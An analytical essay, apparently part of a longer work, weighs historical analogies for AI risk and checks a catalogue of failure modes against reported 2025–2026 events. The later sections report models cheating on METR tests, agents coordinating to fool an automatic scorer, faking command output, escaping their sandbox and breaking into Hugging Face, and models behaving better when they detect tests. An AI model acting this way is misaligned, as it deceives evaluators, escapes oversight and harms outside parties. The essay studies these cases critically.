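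A life insurer can choose a reference class fairly well because it has records of millions of deaths. It can check which traits, such as smoking, affect how long people live. It can also narrow the class to non-smoking men of a certain age and still have thousands of people in it. Superintelligence has no close matches, so its reference class has to include looser comparisons, such as primates and cars, whose relevance nobody can test in the same way.

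In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects every major theory of probability, including those that treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. He suggests that a probability should always have a condition attached. On this view, a 6 percent chance of extinction given that AI resembles a newly arrived great ape is consistent with a 0.6 percent chance given that it resembles one of eighty inventions. They would contradict each other if we dropped the conditions and called both "the probability of extinction from AI".

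Anyone deciding whether to build the system still needs a single estimate, which requires judging how plausible each condition is. The 6 percent and 0.6 percent figures come from history, but the weights given to the two conditions have to come from an argument about AI. Equal weights give an estimate of 3.3 percent, while a weight of 10 percent on the great ape condition gives about 1.1 percent.

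Forecasting from a class of similar events is often called taking the *outside view*, while the *inside view* starts from the details of the case. In a post called *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, criticised people who announce a reference class and then refuse to discuss anything else. Because advocates of the outside view say it works even when it feels wrong, they can dismiss any objection as the sort of intuition they have warned against.

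Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should start a discussion rather than end it. He also responds to the objection that the two sides will just play "reference-class tennis", each answering the other's class with its own favourite. He finds this informative and doesn't think it defeats the method, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and people can see which classes they would have to accept to get a very high or very low estimate.

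His last point is the most persuasive. A person who says the risk is 50 percent and learns that only the case of the large mammals supports that figure can then ask whether AI would really be like the first human hunters in America. The spread of results is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it depends on which classes he thought of and how many versions of each he included. For example, adding a dozen more estimates based on asteroids would lower the average even though the risk from AI would be the same.

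### How well people forecast from past cases

The best-known argument for the outside view comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), they describe a team that Kahneman joined in Israel to write a school course on decision-making. The members' estimates of how long they would need ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a member who was an expert on curriculum design how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team went on to take eight.

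When the expert made his own estimate, he knew about the other teams but didn't think to use them. Kahneman and Lovallo conclude that the outside view, applied with equal skill, is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" than the inside view. The story is memorable partly because of its neat outcome, which makes it better as an illustration than as proof. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner give further support for the outside view in *Superforecasting*, where they report that the best forecasters in large prediction tournaments typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

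Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested forecasting from past cases more directly in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts. In one, artists occupied a gallery and demanded financial support from their government. In another, neighbouring countries moved troops to their border in a dispute over water. The experts predicted what the parties decided by choosing from a short list of outcomes.

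Some experts gave only their judgement. Others had to list similar cases they knew of, rate how closely each resembled the conflict, and say which of the conflict's possible outcomes it matched. An administrator then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, so an expert couldn't explain away an inconvenient result.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
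| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies from experts who knew at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Experts who used past cases methodically did clearly better than experts who didn't, although they were still wrong more than half the time. The 60 percent figure needs more caution because people who had personally dealt with a similar dispute may have known more about such disputes in general, which may explain part of the improvement. In related studies, Green found that people who acted out the conflicts predicted about 62 percent of the decisions without using past cases.

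Green and Armstrong started with a conflict and asked what had happened in others like it, so their experts could list both strikes that succeeded and strikes that failed. Miller started with the failures, which leaves out similar cases that didn't end in failure. He also had no direct experience of most of his subjects, and he didn't rate how closely they resembled AI. The experiment is therefore evidence for a method that a catalogue could adopt. For example, specialists in military history could list armies in the position of the Praetorian Guard and rate their similarity to AI before anyone looks at how each case ended.

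Even then, it's unclear how far the results would apply to AI risk. The eight conflicts were between people, over familiar things such as pay and water, and each had only a few possible outcomes. An expert who thought the Flash Crash was the closest match to an AI failure would forecast a brief panic, while one who chose the arrival of human hunters in America would forecast mass extinction. Green and Armstrong could check their experts' answers because the artists and the governments had already made their decisions.

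## Rival histories that point the other way

Sceptics have precedents too, and sometimes both sides use the same one. The investor Marc Andreessen compares people who want to restrain AI with the nineteenth-century British lawmakers who required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles. *The red flag (not that one)* (John Q, 2026) follows the same history further and draws the opposite lesson. Parliament made the rule for steam traction engines, mainly because they might scare horses, and dropped it in 1878, before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. Speed limits for cars came later, but rich motorists largely ignored them, and Britain scrapped them in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. The next year the government set and enforced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, and deaths fell by more than 10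 percent in the first year.

John Q is right about the flag, which can't have held back cars that nobody had built yet. But his lesson, that a dangerous technology needs rules, also has a limit. Britain could learn from the deaths of 1934 because each crash harmed a few people and left everyone else free to change the law. The two sides disagree about whether people could still change the law after an AI failure.

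### Electricity and "normal technology"

The fullest rival to Miller's catalogue is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control.

Their argument depends on separating AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. A laboratory can improve its methods quickly without speeding up the rest. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little by fitting electric motors into their old buildings.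 The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, trained workers differently and gave them more autonomy. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect the delay to be longest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

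They also treat some of Miller's subjects differently. Miller uses the Flash Crash to warn about speed, while they use it to show that regulators learn, because it led to new circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Miller warns about competitive races, and they reply that such races were common in American steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation. Companies in those industries neglected safety until regulators made them bear the cost.

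Like Miller's examples, these were selected by outcome, but these cases ended well. Narayanan and Kapoor do mention social media as an exception, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. Their list supports the claim that societies can bring a dangerous industry under control, but it doesn't show how often they succeed or how many people die before they do.

The electricity precedent is also about how fast a technology spreads, so it reassures us about catastrophe only if the danger comes from widespread use. Narayanan and Kapoor say the danger mostly does. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still being tested. The harm was small by the standards of this debate, but it reached outsiders without any of the slow changes that factories had to make.

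### The reply from the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by members of the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. The reply argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

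Both sets of figures can be true. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI, but her hospital still works much as it did before, like a factory that put electric motors in its old building. We therefore can't choose between the two histories by surveying how many people use AI.

The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about where the danger starts. Its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory already has the latest model, knows how to use it and needs few permissions, so it could use AI to speed up AI research long before most hospitals had changed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, without a decisive moment. The reply is that a gradual increase can still be very steep.

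They also challenge the idea that past technologies should settle how risky AI is. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two attitudes to the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rising number of cases, while "base-raters" doubted the worst outcomes because most of the world usually doesn't change quickly. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that people not treat uncertainty as proof of safety.

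The COVID-19 pandemic alone doesn't show that people who extrapolate from rapid growth are usually right. American officials who expected a swine flu epidemic in 1976 were wrong. They relied largely on the pattern of past epidemics, whereas in 2020 the number of infected people was already growing fast. The comparison suggests giving more weight to a measured trend in the danger itself than to a pattern in past events. Whether this lesson applies to AI depends on whether such a trend exists there.

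### The objection that AI is different

People who fear AI often answer a reassuring precedent by saying that AI is different. In 2026 some sceptics complained that this makes the fear impossible to test. They said that people who hold it tend to exclude superintelligence from every sample of past events, assume that enough intelligence can get around any obstacle, and find a new difference whenever someone offers a new comparison. They also argued that today's AI systems can't count as evidence against the fear, because it is always about a later system. They added that historians with full archives still can't agree on what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

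This complaint is also a problem for anyone who relies on Miller's catalogue. If AI is too different for the history of electricity to reassure us, the fall of the Incas may not be a reason for alarm either. A writer who accepts one precedent and rejects the other needs a reason other than preferring its conclusion.

The best answer to a rival precedent is to explain how AI differs from it and what follows. Television could never have done all human mental work, so the fact that it didn't is almost no evidence about whether AI will. Electric motors could not do research, but AI can already do some of the research that improves AI. Electrification took so long because people had to change buildings and working habits. That precedent applies fairly well to a hospital adopting AI, which faces many of the same obstacles, but less well to a laboratory whose models write code for the next model.

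Put this way, the claim can be proved wrong. If AI takes over more and more of the research and progress doesn't speed up, the difference matters less than people feared. No such result could disprove the claim that a superintelligence would somehow find a way around any obstacle, so that claim deserves much less weight. The historians' disagreements weaken both sides' arguments, since the lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from electrification is also a claim about causes.

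### Scorpions, matches and the Manhattan Project

In the autumn of 2026, after people inside leading AI companies warned of extinction, commentators looked to the history of nuclear weapons for guidance. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth recommends several metaphors from that history. In 1953 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Game theorists often paired this image with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. Cooperation can become stable if they play repeatedly, and Kluth thinks something like this happened in the Cold War.

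He doubts that the race between AI companies, or between the United States and China, is that stable. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's picture of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Either could start a fire by accident while trying to frighten the other, though neither would do it on purpose. The corresponding game is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

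The game of chicken depends on both drivers knowing that a crash would be fatal. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb does to a city, but there has been no comparable event with AI. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes that, and doesn't believe AI could cause a catastrophe, has no reason to slow down.

Kluth himself says the metaphors fail once AI systems become players, because the scorpions and drivers stood for people, who instinctively avoid catastrophe. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* similarly points out that during the Cold War somebody had to give the order to attack, and on a few important occasions somebody refused.

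The two articles also take different lessons from nuclear diplomacy. Kluth finds hope in the treaties that followed President Kennedy's warning about a nuclear sword of Damocles, and recommends a joint slowdown that each side can verify. *The Nation* goes back to 1945, when its editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for international control of the bomb. By October of that year the magazine considered world government unfeasible, and the Cold War soon ended hopes of cooperation. Nuclear history can support either lesson, depending on which years a reader considers.

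*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that the nuclear comparison is misdirecting American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The next year the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Accepting this comparison means accepting that the main task is to get advanced AI first. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers, which is hard to arrange during a race.

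She does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide largely alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress have proposed limiting it. But a missile does its damage within about half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Requiring a second person's approval could therefore prevent a nuclear attack, but it would not address the later misuse of a released model.

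### Parallels that console

The historian Adam Tooze thinks historical parallels tend to comfort people. In his view, people who feel uncertain turn to history and find a story with a reassuring end, often without saying so (Tooze 2026, *Against historic normalization*). In these stories, fascism was terrible but the Allies defeated it, and the nuclear arms race was frightening but governments managed it. He adds that people talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he asks whether anyone would mention these histories so casually if they had truly nightmarish endings.

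His own objection to the Manhattan Project comparison is economic. Winding down the project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might seriously damage the American economy. Tooze's *what times are these* also describes AI as the driving force of American capital accumulation since 2022. If he is right, the nuclear precedent makes restraint look easier than it would be with AI.

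Critics of catalogues like Miller's make the opposite charge, that parallels frighten people. Each side is right about a different kind of history. Miller chose cases because they ended badly, so his readers see few recoveries. The great crises that everyone remembers tend to be ones their own country survived, so people already know the outcome when they draw the parallel. An American who compares AI to the Cold War knows that no nuclear war followed, and may feel safer without having learned anything about AI.

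Tooze goes too far if he means that historical parallels always console. Few people would find a comparison with the Aztecs comforting, and Miller's readers plainly didn't. Tooze's argument about money also needs the Manhattan Project, because the contrast makes today's dependence on AI investment stand out. In effect, he uses the precedent to identify a difference, which is one of the better uses for a precedent.

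Burke, in *The News*, gives a reason to be careful with Tooze's alternative of recognising that we may be in something radically new. People usually name a historical break after it has happened, as they did with the Industrial Revolution. Burke says that when companies announce the break in advance, they are partly trying to attract money and power by presenting themselves as its rightful leaders. A claim that AI has no precedent can therefore be as self-serving as a claim that it has a comforting one. The claim may still be true, but this is a reason to ask for evidence from someone who isn't selling the technology.

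### How people settle on a history

People don't necessarily choose between such comparisons by weighing them. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported an experiment in which political science students read about an imaginary crisis and said what the United States should do. An aggressive dictatorship was threatening a small democracy, and Gilovich varied only details that had no bearing on the decision. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, which suggested the Second World War and the failure to stop Hitler at Munich. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

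Students who read the version with echoes of Munich recommended more forceful intervention. But when Gilovich asked how closely the crisis resembled each war, the two groups gave similar ratings. The students seem to have followed the cues without noticing, so asking people why they find a comparison convincing may not reveal the real reason.

Students with nothing at stake might be easier to sway than experienced officials. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied real decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992), using declassified documents and interviews with people who had advised President Johnson on Vietnam. Some scholars thought officials used analogies only to justify decisions they had already made. Khong tested this by examining what officials said in private as well as in public, and by comparing the options they considered with those each analogy would support.

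Khong found that the Korean War mattered most as a precedent. American troops had driven back a communist invasion there, which suggested that intervention in Vietnam could work. But China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, which suggested keeping the war in Vietnam limited. Khong argues that this helps explain why Johnson chose gradual escalation in 1965 over both withdrawal and the heaviest bombing proposed. A general wish to resist communism explains less, because it would have fitted several of the options.

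One senior official, George Ball, objected. He pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and United Nations support and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a weak government and an internal rebellion. He thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was the better guide. His colleagues replied that the United States was much stronger than France, and they kept using Korea as their precedent. Ball was doing roughly what Bartha's test requires when he asked which features the earlier success had depended on, but he didn't change the decision.

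Khong's evidence can't completely rule out that Johnson's advisers had already decided to stay in Vietnam and favored the Korean analogy because it supported that decision. But the private records make it hard to treat the analogy as mere public relations. Policymakers who talk about a new Manhattan Project may also mean it as more than a slogan.

The influence of a comparison has limits. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes a 2011 experiment about crime. People who read that crime was a "beast" favoured policing and punishment, while those who read that it was a "virus" put more emphasis on policies like those used in public health. But most people in both groups still preferred law and order, so the metaphor changed only the size of that majority.

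### Fifty-five analogies and two views of progress

Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, electricity and a pollutant. Each analogy makes some policies seem natural. If AI is seen as a product, for example, the obvious response is a product safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development. Some disputes over analogies reach the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others replied that the programs are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, and that training them is therefore lawful.

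An analogy used to forecast can be wrong. If AI spreads through the economy in five years, electrification will have been a bad guide to its speed, however useful it was for thinking about factories. Maas says that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which may be true for a judge choosing which existing rule to extend.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that experts who disagree about AI's future are often disagreeing about the history of technology. They contrast "transformationalists", who think AI that matches or surpasses people will change society profoundly, with a mixed group of "skeptics". The two groups disagree on three questions that knowing how today's models work doesn't answer: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what path technological progress follows over the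 long run.

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks a new one then takes over and rises more steeply, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

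Kurzweil will seem plausible to a reader who thinks of computer chips, and Narayanan and Kapoor will to one who thinks of factory owners waiting forty years for their electric motors to pay off. Both histories are accurate, but the first describes the capabilities of machines and the second describes how people use them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, and say that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other.

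### What could decide between them

Rival histories are easier to compare when their supporters say what they expect to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions for this purpose, and the AI Futures Project responded to several of them.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI forecast events such as elections much better than trained teams of people? | No, because people are already close to the limit | Probably somewhat better, since people have no special claim to the limit |
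| Can AI persuade people to act against their own interests much better than trained persuaders can? | No | There is no reason to place the limit at the human level |
| What happens as AI takes over AI research? | Automation increases gradually, with no decisive moment | AI starts to improve itself in a loop between about 2027 and 2035, and progress becomes very steep |
| How soon does AI transform society? | Over decades | Much sooner |

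The prediction about persuasion needs a careful test. Narayanan and Kapoor object to experiments in which people only change an opinion or give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. A suitable experiment would have to persuade people to do something that harms them, and few ethics boards would allow that.

AI research is the most important test, because the AI Futures Project's whole scenario depends on it. Some evidence has already appeared. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with "substantial uncertainty". On the simplest reading, the pace had doubled, and without AI help it would have risen by 20 percent.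 That would be the kind of measured trend that the growthers had in 2020.

Readers have good reasons not to rely on this estimate yet. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, withheld the most useful evidence from publication and was about to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reports that Anthropic also warned in the documents for that sale that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies list many possible risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't strong evidence that the acceleration will happen. One doubling also doesn't show whether each improvement makes the next one easier, which a self-improvement loop would require.

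Narayanan's own precedent for AI research is software development. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, and a year earlier people had expected this to produce far more new software. According to him, teams release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He predicts that even if AI did every well-defined task in most office jobs, there would be no sudden jump, because people would still do the work that is hard to specify. This is a much closer comparison than electrification because it involves the same technology, but software teams mostly build products for customers, while a laboratory that improves its own coding model also improves the tool it will use next.

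If progress at the laboratories keeps accelerating while people do less and less of the work, Narayanan's prediction will look doubtful. The AI Futures Project's prediction will look doubtful if the pace levels off even though AI does nearly all the coding and experiments. Neither result would show directly whether AI is dangerous, since progress could be fast and safe, or slow and still leave people dependent on systems they can't replace. But Narayanan agrees that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could upset the balance of control. He thinks regulating that loop would be better than limiting computing power.

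## Checking the failure modes against AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Miller published his catalogue in December 2025, so what AI systems and their developers did in 2026 is a partial test of it. He made no dated predictions, and his failure modes are so broad that events in any year would probably have matched several of them. But evidence about AI itself doesn't depend on an analogy to other fields.

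### Cheating on a test of ability

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here meant trying to exploit a bug in the test or use a method the task didn't allow. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

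The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores the cheating.

| How METR scores attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It instead relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

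This is direct evidence of proxy gaming, and the main harm was that evaluators could no longer tell how capable the model was. METR says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes how training can encourage cheating. One task asked a model to recreate software it could test but not see. The model found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. It also points out that people often want an AI system to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to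 decide what to penalise.

This case supports Miller's general claim about proxies better than the melamine fraud does, because training of this kind needs no intent to deceive.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also began with a test. OpenAI was running many copies of its models as *agents*, AI systems that can act on a computer as well as write text. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, though some of these tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

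*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in about 1,300 transcripts. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had found a way to produce the hidden text for any task. But they mistakenly believed the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious, so they spent days trying to make it look legitimate. They recruited "sacrificial" agents, which ended their own attempts so the others could learn how the scorer worked.

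About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn about the scorer so they could fool it. OpenAI's report describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to find the solutions online. Some agents gave that reason, but as a group they already had a way to produce the answers, and they went on to attack another company because they expected an inspection.

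Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the hardest 22 percent of tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. This suggests that near-impossible tasks contributed to the cheating. OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording contributed.

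#### Was it too fast to stop?

OpenAI's report makes it possible to test Miller's warning about speed by comparing what the agents did with what the staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet, partly by sharing information | An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal software service | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it didn't need to stop |
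| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service | OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| 19–20 July | Gained further control inside OpenAI's systems | An alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

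When one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. But the attack as a whole took days, and OpenAI had its first warning signs more than six weeks before. The people in charge had more time to respond than they used, as at Knight Capital, where nobody acted on 97 automatic e-mails.

OpenAI has since tried to react faster. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The extra monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. An hour would have been quick enough in July if somebody had understood the alert, but it might not be for more capable agents. The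 incident therefore gives some support to Miller's warning, but it doesn't show that human supervision is already too slow.

#### The agents that didn't join

If 700 of 1,200 agents took part in the attack, about 500 didn't. Miller's chapters on conquest and hired power contain no such comparison. These figures don't give a general rate of misbehaviour, because all the agents were already using the message board and some may never have come across the attack. But at least one declined on principle. The LessWrong version of the investigators' summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quotes reasoning in which the agent called another agent's actions malicious and decided not to participate.

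Researchers can also repeat an AI test under different conditions, whereas they can't rerun a historical case such as the Praetorian Guard. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises computer systems and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. That is encouraging, though OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

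### Behaving well for the inspector

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied that last problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to reason about rules against *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

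However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that the more aware a model was of being tested, the less often it acted covertly. They couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising the tests. The models may behave worse outside tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. The study doesn't cover the case that worries Miller most, in which a model already has a hidden aim and behaves well to protect it.

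The agents in the Hugging Face incident did try to hide their cheating. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately faked the output of a command. In the cases METR and Redwood saw, the agents were testing the method, and the fakes were easy to notice. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI says they wrote very openly about these attempts in their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

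None of this shows the process Miller describes, in which inspection removes the clumsy cheats and leaves the skilled ones. To show that, researchers would need to find that successive models got better at hiding as inspection got stricter.

Such a trend would be difficult to detect. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because a company that notices cheating would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR may become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that both more and less visible cheating can support Miller's warning. METR says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell improvement from concealment. It also approves of OpenAI's practice of not penalising a model for what it writes in its chain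 of thought, because such penalties could teach the model to conceal its intentions.

### Persuading people

Miller's chapter on the rewriting of values relies mostly on parasites, cults and propaganda. The best direct evidence comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), which found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

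Because the study measured donations, its result is stronger than a change of opinion on a questionnaire. The result also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't greatly outperform trained persuaders, though they don't accept charitable donations as a test. But people can donate without changing what they value. Miller fears a population that willingly serves an AI system's goals, which would require lasting changes in many people who also talk to friends and hear other arguments. The study makes the first step towards that more believable, but no one has observed the later steps.

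### Racing and pausing

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence of competitive pressure. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's own rules are now very close to Miller's argument that cautious companies must keep up or lose.

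OpenAI's conduct that summer is evidence to the contrary. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training restarted on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences and repaired the weaknesses they found.

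OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

A company that thought any delay would be fatal wouldn't have done these things. But both training pauses were short and followed embarrassing failures, and OpenAI isn't known to have lost its position because of either. The pauses show that a leading company can briefly stop training to fix problems. A pause long enough for a rival to overtake the company would be a better test of Miller's claim.

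### Switching a system off

Miller's example of entrenchment in AI is GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back in 2025 after users protested. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. Users' attachment can therefore delay a model's removal, but in this case only by about six months.

OpenAI also acted quickly against the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything that used that family of models, but six days later it found one more version still running. Governments can also intervene. In June, a US export-control directive was keeping Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from the public (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

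These systems were easier to switch off than the ones Miller has in mind. The internal model had no customers, and Fable 5 was new. Users are more likely to come to depend on a supplier than on any one model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three suppliers provide the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. If all of one supplier's models shared a fault, switching them off would be far more disruptive than withdrawing GPT-4o.

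### All thirteen modes

The table lists the best direct evidence for each failure mode and the main reason to discount that evidence. The last column shows what would confirm the more serious version of Miller's warning.

| Failure mode | Best direct evidence | Evidence against, or main limit | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power asymmetry | Agents briefly controlled parts of two companies' computer systems | People regained control | A lasting takeover |
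| Instrumental power-seeking | Agents collected passwords and access to do better on a test | The access served one narrow task | Systems with many different goals all seeking broad power |
| Hired power turning inward | Agents used access that OpenAI had given them for their work to organise their cheating | OpenAI could revoke it | An AI system that coerces or replaces its operator |
| Proxy optimisation | Sol cheated, and OpenAI's training rewarded another model for cheating | Evaluators detected much of it | A catastrophe caused by a gamed score |
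| Speed | Hundreds of agents copied an attack within hours | Staff had weeks of warning signs | A failure too fast for a prepared team |
| Rewriting of values | AI was more persuasive than human experts | The measured effects were opinions and donations | Lasting change in a population's values |
| Competitive races | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | OpenAI paused training twice | A disaster clearly caused by racing |
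| Suffering | None | Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer | An AI system that keeps producing suffering because it is useful |
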